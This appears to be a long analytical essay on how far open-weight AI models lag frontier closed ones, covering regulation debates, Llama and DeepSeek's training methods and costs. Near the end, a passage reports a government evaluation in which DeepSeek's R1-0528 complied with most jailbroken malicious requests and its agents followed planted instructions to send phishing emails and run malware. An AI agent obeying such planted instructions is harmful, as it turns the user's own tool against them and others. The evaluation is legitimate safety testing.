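| 5 times | 21 months | 17 months | 11 months |

Someone who applied the image-recognition rate to language models in 2023 would have expected a lag about twice as long as the sixfold rate implies. They could have estimated the leaders' compute advantage correctly and still badly overestimated how much time regulators would have.

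The lag also grows slowly as the compute advantage increases. With a sixfold yearly gain, doubling *R* adds less than five months, so a policy that halved every follower's compute would lengthen the lag by only that much unless it also slowed their progress in efficiency.

*g* is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22 for the contribution of better algorithms to the falling price of running open-weight models, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That estimate is for running models, not training them, but it shows how wide such intervals can be. A tenfold compute advantage would give a lag of about 14 months if *g* were at the top of that interval and more than five years if it were at the bottom.

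A tenfold advantage is realistic. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But the formula leaves out factors that could make the real lag longer or shorter.

It assumes that the follower's compute never grows. If the follower doubles its compute every year, *g* effectively doubles to 12, and the lag for a tenfold advantage falls from 15 months to 11. Followers can also train on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). Epoch AI guesses that this cuts the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut the compute to a third, the 15-month lag would fall to eight months.

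Other omissions make the formula's lag too short. Followers have to discover or copy the leader's methods, and even then a training run takes perhaps three months. Some methods also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute increases. These are the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and the better balance between model size and training data that DeepMind found with Chinchilla. A small follower's *g* may therefore be much lower than the leader's.

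Secrecy would have a similar effect, since a follower cannot use methods it does not know about. Aschenbrenner's forecast relied on this. But Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Knowing that a method works seems to help competitors a lot, even if they have to work out the details themselves.

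The formula's largest omission is the decision to publish weights. It estimates when a follower could train an equivalent model, but the open-weight lag continues indefinitely if no follower publishes its weights, and there is no lag if the leader publishes its own. Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag between open models and the frontier, but pointed out that the future lag depends on which companies choose to release open models, and that several have changed their minds.

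### The objections in 2023

In early May 2023, an internal Google document leaked, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, published long extracts. In the document, a researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. The researcher wrote that open models were closing the gap astonishingly quickly, and that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. According to Calcalist, the researcher said this burst of activity began with the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March.

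The $100 paid only for adapting a model that Meta had already trained at much greater expense. The memo is therefore weak evidence that people outside the large companies could build a frontier model, but better evidence against relying on closed weights, because a single leak had given thousands of people a good model to improve. The researcher also worried about Google's commercial position. A cheap chatbot can be good enough to take customers from Google even if it is far less capable than GPT-4 at difficult tasks.

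Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement. They said a government could make data centres report large users of compute, but as training got cheaper it would have to monitor ever smaller users, in every country. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train.

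The Falcon example is weaker than it looks. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly prices that Kapoor and Narayanan give, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate holds only at the low end of those prices or with a bulk discount. More importantly, those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10²³ operations even at peak speed, while training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, at least 16 times as many. Falcon showed that models of GPT-3's scale had become affordable, but a model of GPT-4's scale still needed far more compute.

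Kapoor and Narayanan also addressed the narrower proposal to license only models above a compute threshold. They accepted that it might be more feasible, but said it would "at most, buy a few years of time". The formula gives a similar estimate of about two and a half years for a hundredfold compute advantage and a sixfold yearly gain. Many supporters of regulation could have agreed with this, but they disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about whether a few years were worth the drawbacks of licensing.

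Pilz, Heim and Brown valued the extra time because governments could use it to prepare defences. Kapoor and Narayanan warned that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models, that thousands of applications built on one model would share its security flaws, and that the companies could use their position to dismiss outside critics as uninformed. Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that their own proposal could concentrate power and let industry capture the regulator, and had suggested limiting the burden on smaller developers. Neither side could weigh these dangers against the benefit of a delay, partly because nobody knew how long the delay would last or what governments would do with it.

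A different objection was that critics of open models had not shown how much danger the models add. In early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this objection into a framework for assessing marginal risk. An analyst has to identify a specific threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, and show how much risk an open model adds and how hard that added risk is to defend against. The analyst should also state any uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

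Anderljung and colleagues had already accepted the principle, writing that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. The two groups differed more about what to do while the evidence was missing. If a regulator waits for proof of marginal risk, it may come only after somebody has published the model, when it is too late to withdraw it. Acting without proof may block useful models because of a danger that does not exist.

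Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. For example, a developer could give selected researchers enough access to study a model without publishing its weights. Pilz, Heim and Brown supported this approach because it allows outside scrutiny without immediately giving everyone the model's capabilities.

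Controlled access can replace publication if the aim is to let researchers look for flaws. It does less for a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines, or for a company that wants to build on a model without depending on a competitor. It also protects the public much less once another developer publishes an equivalent model, because releasing the restricted one then adds much less risk.

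## Llama, 2023 to 2024: a lag of about a year

Between February 2023 and July 2024, Meta took open-weight models from about GPT-3's level to about GPT-4's. Today's best open-weight models are far better than any Llama model of that period, and the lag of "about a year" that researchers measured in 2024 is out of date. Meta's progress was the first real test of the 2023 case for regulating a few frontier developers, and it showed that one of the premises was wrong.

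### From a leak to a policy of publishing

Meta announced the first LLaMA models in February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. As with OPT-175B, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, despite being less than a tenth of the size. The weights leaked about a week after the announcement, and Meta's requests that websites remove the copies had little effect. Because of the leak, the lag for GPT-3, still unsettled at the end of 2022, was at most about 33 months.

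Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 to anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses with up to 700 million monthly users. It released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024.

Llama 2 was clearly behind the frontier. *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a survey from that November, reported that Llama 2 and other open models were widely believed to be behind GPT-3.5, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, and further behind GPT-4. It also found that the best open models already beat GPT-3.5 on some standard tests. By the following spring, the gap looked much smaller. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) noted that on several benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 matched or beat closed models that were only a few months older.

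### Meta spent as much as OpenAI had

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the scores from its own runs of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% (June 2023 version) |
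| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | Open | 8.1 × 10²³ | 25% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Closed | No estimate | 48% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | Open | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Closed | No estimate | 56% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

Most of the scores have a standard error of three or four percentage points, so small differences between them may be due to chance. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it with a 90% interval of 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

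GPT-4 took 26 times as much compute as Llama 2-70B on the central estimate, and at least 10 times as much at the bottom of the interval. A year later, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which had nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 2-70B, on nearly eight times as much text. This took about 47 times as much compute as Llama 2-70B, and probably almost twice as much as GPT-4. The total was still well below the 10²⁶ FLOP that regulators were then discussing as a threshold.

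Based on figures in Epoch AI's notes, the final training run would have cost roughly €50 million, excluding staff, experiments and failed runs. Meta's Nvidia H100 chips have a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, and the run achieved about 40% of that, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 27 million chip-hours. The estimate assumes a rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour, which appears in the notes for a different model.

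The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 came from Meta, not from outsiders who had found a cheap way to copy it. Training costs were falling, as Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed out, but Meta caught up mainly by paying for a GPT-4-sized training run. The rough formula for the lag in the previous section does not apply to a follower like Meta, because a company willing to match the leader's budget doesn't have to wait for training to become more efficient. It needs only the time to buy the chips, learn the methods and run the training.

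### Epoch AI's estimate of about one year

Ben Cottier, who had studied the spread of GPT-3, led a broader study for Epoch AI in November 2024, *How far behind are open models?* According to TIME, the researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the best open and closed models by their performance on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and by the compute used to train them, a rougher guide to capability.

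Cottier concluded that the best open model performed as well as closed models had about one year earlier. In the study's best-known case, Llama 3.1-405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the range behind the study's average as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That difference matters for policy because a government might be able to commission tests and read the results in 5 months, but it would struggle to pass a law or vaccinate a population in that time.

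Even a single test can give very different lags. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3-70B passed GPT-4's score in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's release. Three months later, Llama 3.1-405B scored slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus, which was less than five months old, and GPT-4o, which was ten weeks old. Given the standard errors, both results are best read as ties. The lag was more than a year for GPT-4's level and less than five months for Claude 3 Opus's higher level.

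The lag in training compute can also be calculated from Epoch AI's data. In June 2024, Nvidia published Nemotron-4 340B, which took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, slightly below the central estimate for GPT-4 and well within the interval. Llama 3.1-405B exceeded the central estimate in July. Open-weight models therefore reached GPT-4's training compute 15 or 16 months after its release, about the same as the lag in performance.

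GPT-4 was also an unusual baseline because, as Epoch AI later found, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release, longer than any model since. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The frontier therefore did not advance for most of the 16 months Meta took to catch up. Google and Anthropic, which were well funded and kept their models closed, also needed about a year to pass GPT-4. Measured from the day GPT-4 lost its lead, the open-weight lag was about four months. Epoch AI's later estimates use roughly this starting point, so the fall from "about a year" in 2024 to three months in 2025 is partly due to the change in method.

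Much of the delay that people attributed to closed weights came from OpenAI's lead over every other developer, open or closed. A lead like that gives regulators time whether or not anyone publishes weights, but nobody in 2023 had a good reason to expect the next such lead to last as long.

### Testing the old models again in 2026

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues reran models from 2022 to 2024 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They used four tests for this period: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (harder multiple-choice questions). For each test, they set the best result of the period to 100 and scaled the other results to it, then averaged each model's four scores. They ran the open models with the software and hardware of the time, and the closed models through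 fixed versions of the developers' interfaces.

Llama 2-70B scored 39.9, almost 36 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. Llama 3.1-405B scored 86, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, the best closed model of the period. Cloutier and colleagues count the release of Llama 3.1-405B as the moment open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, so the lag on this measure is about 17 months.

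These 17 months do not confirm Epoch AI's 16, because the two figures measure the distance to different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not the frontier when Llama 2 came out, since GPT-4, which was considerably stronger, had been available for four months. The 36 points therefore understate how far Llama 2 was behind the best closed model.

Llama 3.1-405B also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by more than ten points, so a smaller open model, most likely Llama 3-70B, may well have matched it earlier. Llama 3-70B scored 38% on GPQA Diamond, against 30% for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 17 months are therefore best treated as an upper limit on the lag for GPT-3.5, while Epoch AI's 16 months remain the better estimate for GPT-4.

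The size of the gap in 2023 is also surprising, because Meta had reported in its own paper that Llama 2-70B was close to GPT-3.5 on general knowledge and school mathematics, and well behind only in programming. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference, and so may the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI updates and retires its models, so the version available in 2026 was probably not the one developers had in early 2023, whereas the Llama 2 weights have not changed since Meta published them.

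A retrospective test is more consistent than the scores published at the time because it gives every model the same questions under similar conditions. Many of the earlier scores came from developers who chose their own prompts and settings. But GSM8K and HumanEval have been public since 2021 and TriviaQA since 2017, so later models were more likely to be trained on the answers, accidentally or deliberately. This would raise Llama 3.1's scores relative to those of models from early 2023 and make the lag look shorter than it was.

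WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, avoids this because it first appeared in 2025, after the developers had trained their models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, by WeirdML's makers, tests every major older model they could find and concludes that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Llama 3.1-405B was again the model that matched it. By then, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well ahead of GPT-4. Two quite different methods therefore support a lag of 13 to 16 months for this one level of capability, which is probably the most secure figure for any open-weight lag.

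Retrospective tests cannot show what a policymaker could have known in 2023. Someone who compared Llama 2 with GPT-4 that summer saw that Llama 2 was much weaker, and could reasonably have concluded that open-weight models were several years behind.

### Why Meta gave the weights away

On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, explaining why the company releases its model weights. The most important reason for policy is that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", as TIME quoted the letter. Meta earns its revenue from advertising, so it lost little by publishing Llama, whereas OpenAI would have undercut its main product if it had published GPT-4.

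Meta also expected to gain. Zuckerberg complained that Apple's control over the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed system again. If many developers adopted Llama, they would produce tools and improvements that Meta could use. He compared this to Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed competitors in most data centres. He also thought AI was so competitive that Meta would lose little advantage by giving away any single model.

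According to the letter, outside developers could fine-tune the model, keep their data on their own machines, and run it for about half the price of GPT-4o. The Llama 3.1 licence also let them use the model's outputs to train other models, which Meta's earlier licences had forbidden.

On safety, Zuckerberg argued that many people could inspect an open model, and that large institutions with more computing power could use the same models to hold off smaller malicious actors. He wanted people to judge a model's harm against what anyone could already find with a search engine, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. He thought the Chinese government could probably steal closed models anyway, so keeping them closed would mostly deprive smaller companies and universities of access.

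The commercial reasons convincingly explain why Meta published its models in 2024, but they are poor grounds for expecting it to continue. Zuckerberg also predicted in the letter that future Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry. If that had happened, publishing them would have given away a lead, and the argument that a single model is worth little to competitors would no longer have held. The safety argument may not hold for biotechnology, where Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that outspending an attacker on computing may not help.

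### The premise that failed

Of the five premises behind the 2023 proposals, the one about cost still held in mid-2024, because only a few companies could pay for a model of GPT-4's scale. The premise about regulators' reach also held, at least for Meta, an American company with a great deal to lose from breaking American law. But the assumption that companies rich enough to build such models would keep the weights closed, or that governments would make them, proved wrong. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* noted at the end of 2024 that Meta had committed to publishing its frontier models for the foreseeable future, with some constraints, and that nothing stopped a company from publishing ever more powerful ones.

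Meta wasn't the only company to do so. Nvidia had published Nemotron-4 340B five weeks before Llama 3.1. The day after Llama 3.1 came out, the French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. The model scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Llama 3.1-405B, and Epoch AI estimates that it took as much compute to train as GPT-4. If Meta had decided at the last moment not to release Llama 3.1, the public would still have had a comparable model a day later.

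This weakens proposals that relied on a few developers' restraint, including any hope that voluntary commitments would limit access. It weakens licensing proposals less. A law requiring permission before publication, like the one Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, would have applied to Meta and Nvidia, and a similar European law could have applied to Mistral, though governments may not have wanted such laws.

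Elizabeth Seger, then at the British think tank Demos, told TIME in November 2024 that if the gap between open and closed models widened, regulators could worry less about open ones, because dangerous capabilities would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, regulators would have to consider regulating open models, where "there's no central, regulatable entity". That is true once a model is in circulation, but before release the Llama models had such an entity in Meta, a company based in California.

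### NTIA chose monitoring

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July, one week after the release of Llama 3.1.

NTIA advised against restrictions without relying on a forecast that open-weight models would stay behind. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes a passage in which NTIA wrote that the capabilities of open models were changing and hard to extrapolate from the available evidence. NTIA thought the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of performance. It admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models.

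In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government actively monitor the risks of open-weight models. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, including by restricting access to some models if necessary.

A lag of about a year makes this approach more sensible, because it gives governments and laboratories what Epoch AI's researchers described as a window to assess a capability before it appears in open models. By July 2024, millions of people had used GPT-4 for more than a year without causing a catastrophe, which was decent evidence that an equally strong open model would not cause one either. The evidence was not conclusive, because OpenAI could refuse requests and ban users, and nobody could do that with Llama. But a regulator deciding in March 2023 whether to allow an open GPT-4 would have known much less.

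The approach has two weak points. Monitoring can guide decisions only about models that nobody has published yet, so the government has to recognise a dangerous capability in a closed model and act before someone publishes an open-weight model that has it too. That is difficult with a lag of 16 months and may be impossible with a lag of 4 months. The government also needs power over whoever publishes next. Developers can do little to control how a model is used after they publish it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that research institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted an old Llama model for military purposes. A few days later, Meta announced that it would offer Llama to American defence and security agencies.

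### What people expected from Llama 4

Epoch AI's researchers expected the lag to shorten in 2025, largely because of Llama 4. Meta planned to use far more compute for it than for Llama 3, and most observers expected another open release.

At first the gap grew. OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. Llama 4, released with open weights in April 2025, was a disappointment. Cloutier and colleagues write that it ended a period of optimism about open models. In 2026 Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed. The lag still shortened as forecast, but because of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a much smaller budget than Meta's.

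## DeepSeek V3 and R1: a smaller developer comes close to the frontier

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and those of R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 answers directly, as GPT-4o does. R1 has the same design, but DeepSeek trained it further to work through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does. R1 did about as well as o1 on many published tests. American technology shares fell sharply a week after R1's release.

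Meta had caught up with GPT-4 by paying for a training run of about the same size. DeepSeek passed GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute, and it did so in China, where American regulators have no authority. After R1, it was much harder to defend the beliefs that only a few developers could pay for a model near the frontier and that regulators could reach all of them, though both had still been reasonable after Llama.

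### How V3 needed so little computation

Llama 3.1-405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a *mixture of experts*. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, the experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Such a layer handles each token in three steps:

1. A router gives each expert *i* a score *s*ᵢ for how well it suits the token.
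2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest values of *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *b*ᵢ is a correction for overuse.
3. These eight and the shared expert process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighting the eight by their scores.

Without the correction, a few experts could receive most of the tokens while the chips holding the others sat idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different method. After each training step, DeepSeek lowers *b*ᵢ slightly if expert *i* received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their outputs count, so DeepSeek needed only a very small penalty.

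DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's database lists 3.4 × 10²⁴. Llama 3.1-405B took 11 times as much, almost entirely because it uses 405 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion. Meta trained it on only slightly more text. V3 still scored higher on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues reran, with 94.1 points to Llama's 86.

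DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen, which doubles a chip's peak speed. The benefit was limited because experts on different chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that sending tokens to their experts would alone have taken more than 11 days in the simplest arrangement. Returning the results and running the backward pass would have made the total several times longer, possibly longer than the entire 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by exchanging data while the chips were calculating and by making experts on nearby chips more likely to work on the same token.

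Even so, each chip ran at only about 23% of its peak speed, or about 340 trillion useful operations per second, compared with roughly 400 trillion for each of Meta's H100s. So V3 was cheap because the model needed few operations, not because DeepSeek got more work out of each chip than Meta did.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The main training run accounts for all but about $250,000 of that.

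Many people took this figure for the cost of developing V3. The report states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek refined V3 with examples from an early model of the R1 series, and the $10,000 listed for this final training stage can hardly include the cost of making that model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but Anthropic raised billions because it also had to run experiments, gather data and pay its staff.

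Some sceptics also accused DeepSeek of understating the cost of the training run itself. Epoch AI found this implausible because the reported chip-hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design and size. The fair comparison is with other final training runs. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1-405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported.

Comparing V3 with GPT-4 does not show that V3 was unusually efficient for its time. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 6.2 times as much as V3, though the uncertainty about GPT-4 means the ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 13. V3 came out 21 months later, so if the two models were equally capable, training would have become about 2.8 times more efficient each year. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer in December 2024 could have matched GPT-4 with about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a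 quarter of what V3 took. V3 was considerably better than GPT-4, which accounts for at least some of the extra compute.

DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore roughly in line with the trend. Anyone who took the estimates of algorithmic progress seriously in 2023 could have predicted a model like V3, but it would have been much harder to predict that a Chinese company would build it and release the weights.

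### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek started with the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. Simple rules set the reward based on whether the final answer was correct or the code ran properly, and whether the response followed the required format.

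For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward *r*ᵢ. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes 64 answers to a mathematics problem and 16 are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely. If all 64 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why a strong starting model matters so much, and why Epoch AI thinks building V3 was most of the difficulty in building R1.

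The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages, often English and Chinese. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the fix. DeepSeek started again from the V3 base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, and repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then had the model generate many solutions and used about 600,000 of the best for further training, along with 200,000 examples of other tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to cause harm.

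Epoch AI estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming 8,000 training steps with 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. DeepSeek had used the same question and answer counts in earlier work but did not state them for R1, so the estimate could easily be double the true figure. Epoch AI roughly estimates that all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost $1 million.

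DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, not to R1 being more efficient.

R1 also shows how a follower can catch up much faster than its compute suggests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Under the rough lag formula, a tenfold disadvantage means a 15-month wait, but R1 arrived about four months after o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released. The likely explanation is that most of o1's compute had gone into an older base model, probably GPT-4o. DeepSeek had already been working on its own base model, so when OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek only had to add a step that cost about $1 million.

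### How far behind was DeepSeek?

Estimates of DeepSeek's lag in the winter of 2024–25 range from under four months to almost ten.

| Model | Tests | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |
| V3 | Cloutier and colleagues' tests for 2022–24 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7.5 months |
| V3 | Artificial Analysis index | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 9.8 months |
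| R1 | Epoch Capabilities Index | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4.3 months |

On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the period, V3 scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5. Both models had nearly mastered these tests, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

The Artificial Analysis index consists of much harder tests, including one on using a computer's command line. On yaroslavvb's chart of the index, V3 has the widest lag of any leading open-weight model. According to the chart's notes, 2023 models score so low on these tests that their order is unreliable, and this may be partly true of 2024 models too. On the Epoch AI index, V3 scores ten points higher than Claude 3 Opus, which it supposedly only matched. But that score is probably too high, because Epoch AI gives the same score to the December 2024 version and a March 2025 update, so neither index measures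 V3's lag very reliably.

The estimates also differ depending on which models are compared. OpenAI had already released o1-preview and the full o1 when V3 came out in December 2024, so comparing V3 with GPT-4o leaves out the best closed models of the time. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and closed most of the gap with those models. It scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between o1-preview's 135 and o1's 142.

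An analysis of 17 public and private benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. It records when an open-weight model first passes each score level, and R1 passed several levels that o1-preview had been the first to reach 4.3 months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long it took an open-weight model to fully match o1-preview on a set of reasoning tests. R1 was 12.1 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with R1-0528, a May 2025 update released 8.5 months after o1-preview.

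R1 was therefore about four months behind the first reasoning model on some tests, and had not yet caught up with it on others. Based on V3, Epoch AI judged at the time that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. The lag that winter seems to have been roughly four to eight months. This was shorter than the 16 months Meta took to match GPT-4, but long enough that calling DeepSeek level with OpenAI was an exaggeration.

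### The American government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, which was released that August, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. In December, CAISI published the following scores, given as percentages of tasks solved, with its evaluation of another Chinese model.

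| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
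| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", which is a fair description of the cyber results. GPT-5 solved almost twice as many Cybench tasks as V3.1. But V3.1 was within about a point of the best American model on MMLU-Pro, and it beat Opus 4, then four months old, in science and mathematics. DeepSeek's models were strongest on questions with short, checkable answers, the kind that R1's training had rewarded, and weakest on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. This is another reason people who tested R1 mainly on mathematics thought it was closer to the frontier than it was.

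CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1 for similar performance, which contradicted the belief that Chinese models were always cheaper. In 2026, however, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The largest differences were in security. Under a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. R1-0528's compliance adds less to the risk of deliberate misuse than the 94% figure suggests, because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals. Hijacking matters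 more for ordinary users, who may not know that their agent is following someone else's instructions.

Despite these weaknesses, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, by CAISI's count. A US ban on publishing powerful weights would not have affected these downloads. The best American open-weight model in the comparison, gpt-oss, was weaker than V3.1 on everything in the table except the cyber tests.

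### Why DeepSeek caught up

DeepSeek developed much of the method itself and had published a good deal of it before anyone outside the field noticed. V3's expert design and its technique for reducing memory use in long conversations both appeared in 2024 with its predecessor, V2. The reinforcement-learning algorithm also came from earlier DeepSeek work. Other parts built on years of public research by American companies, including the Transformer. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports that some specialists doubted how much of the engineering was new, but it considers V3 extremely good for the compute used. Whether the ideas were new matters little for the lag, because a follower gains as much from using a known method well as from inventing one.

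Chip restrictions explain part of V3's engineering. The H800's main link between chips runs at less than half the speed of the H100's, so DeepSeek had a strong reason to keep the data traffic of the model's experts off slow connections. But the engineering mostly recovered performance that the restrictions had taken away, and DeepSeek would presumably have trained V3 faster on H100s.

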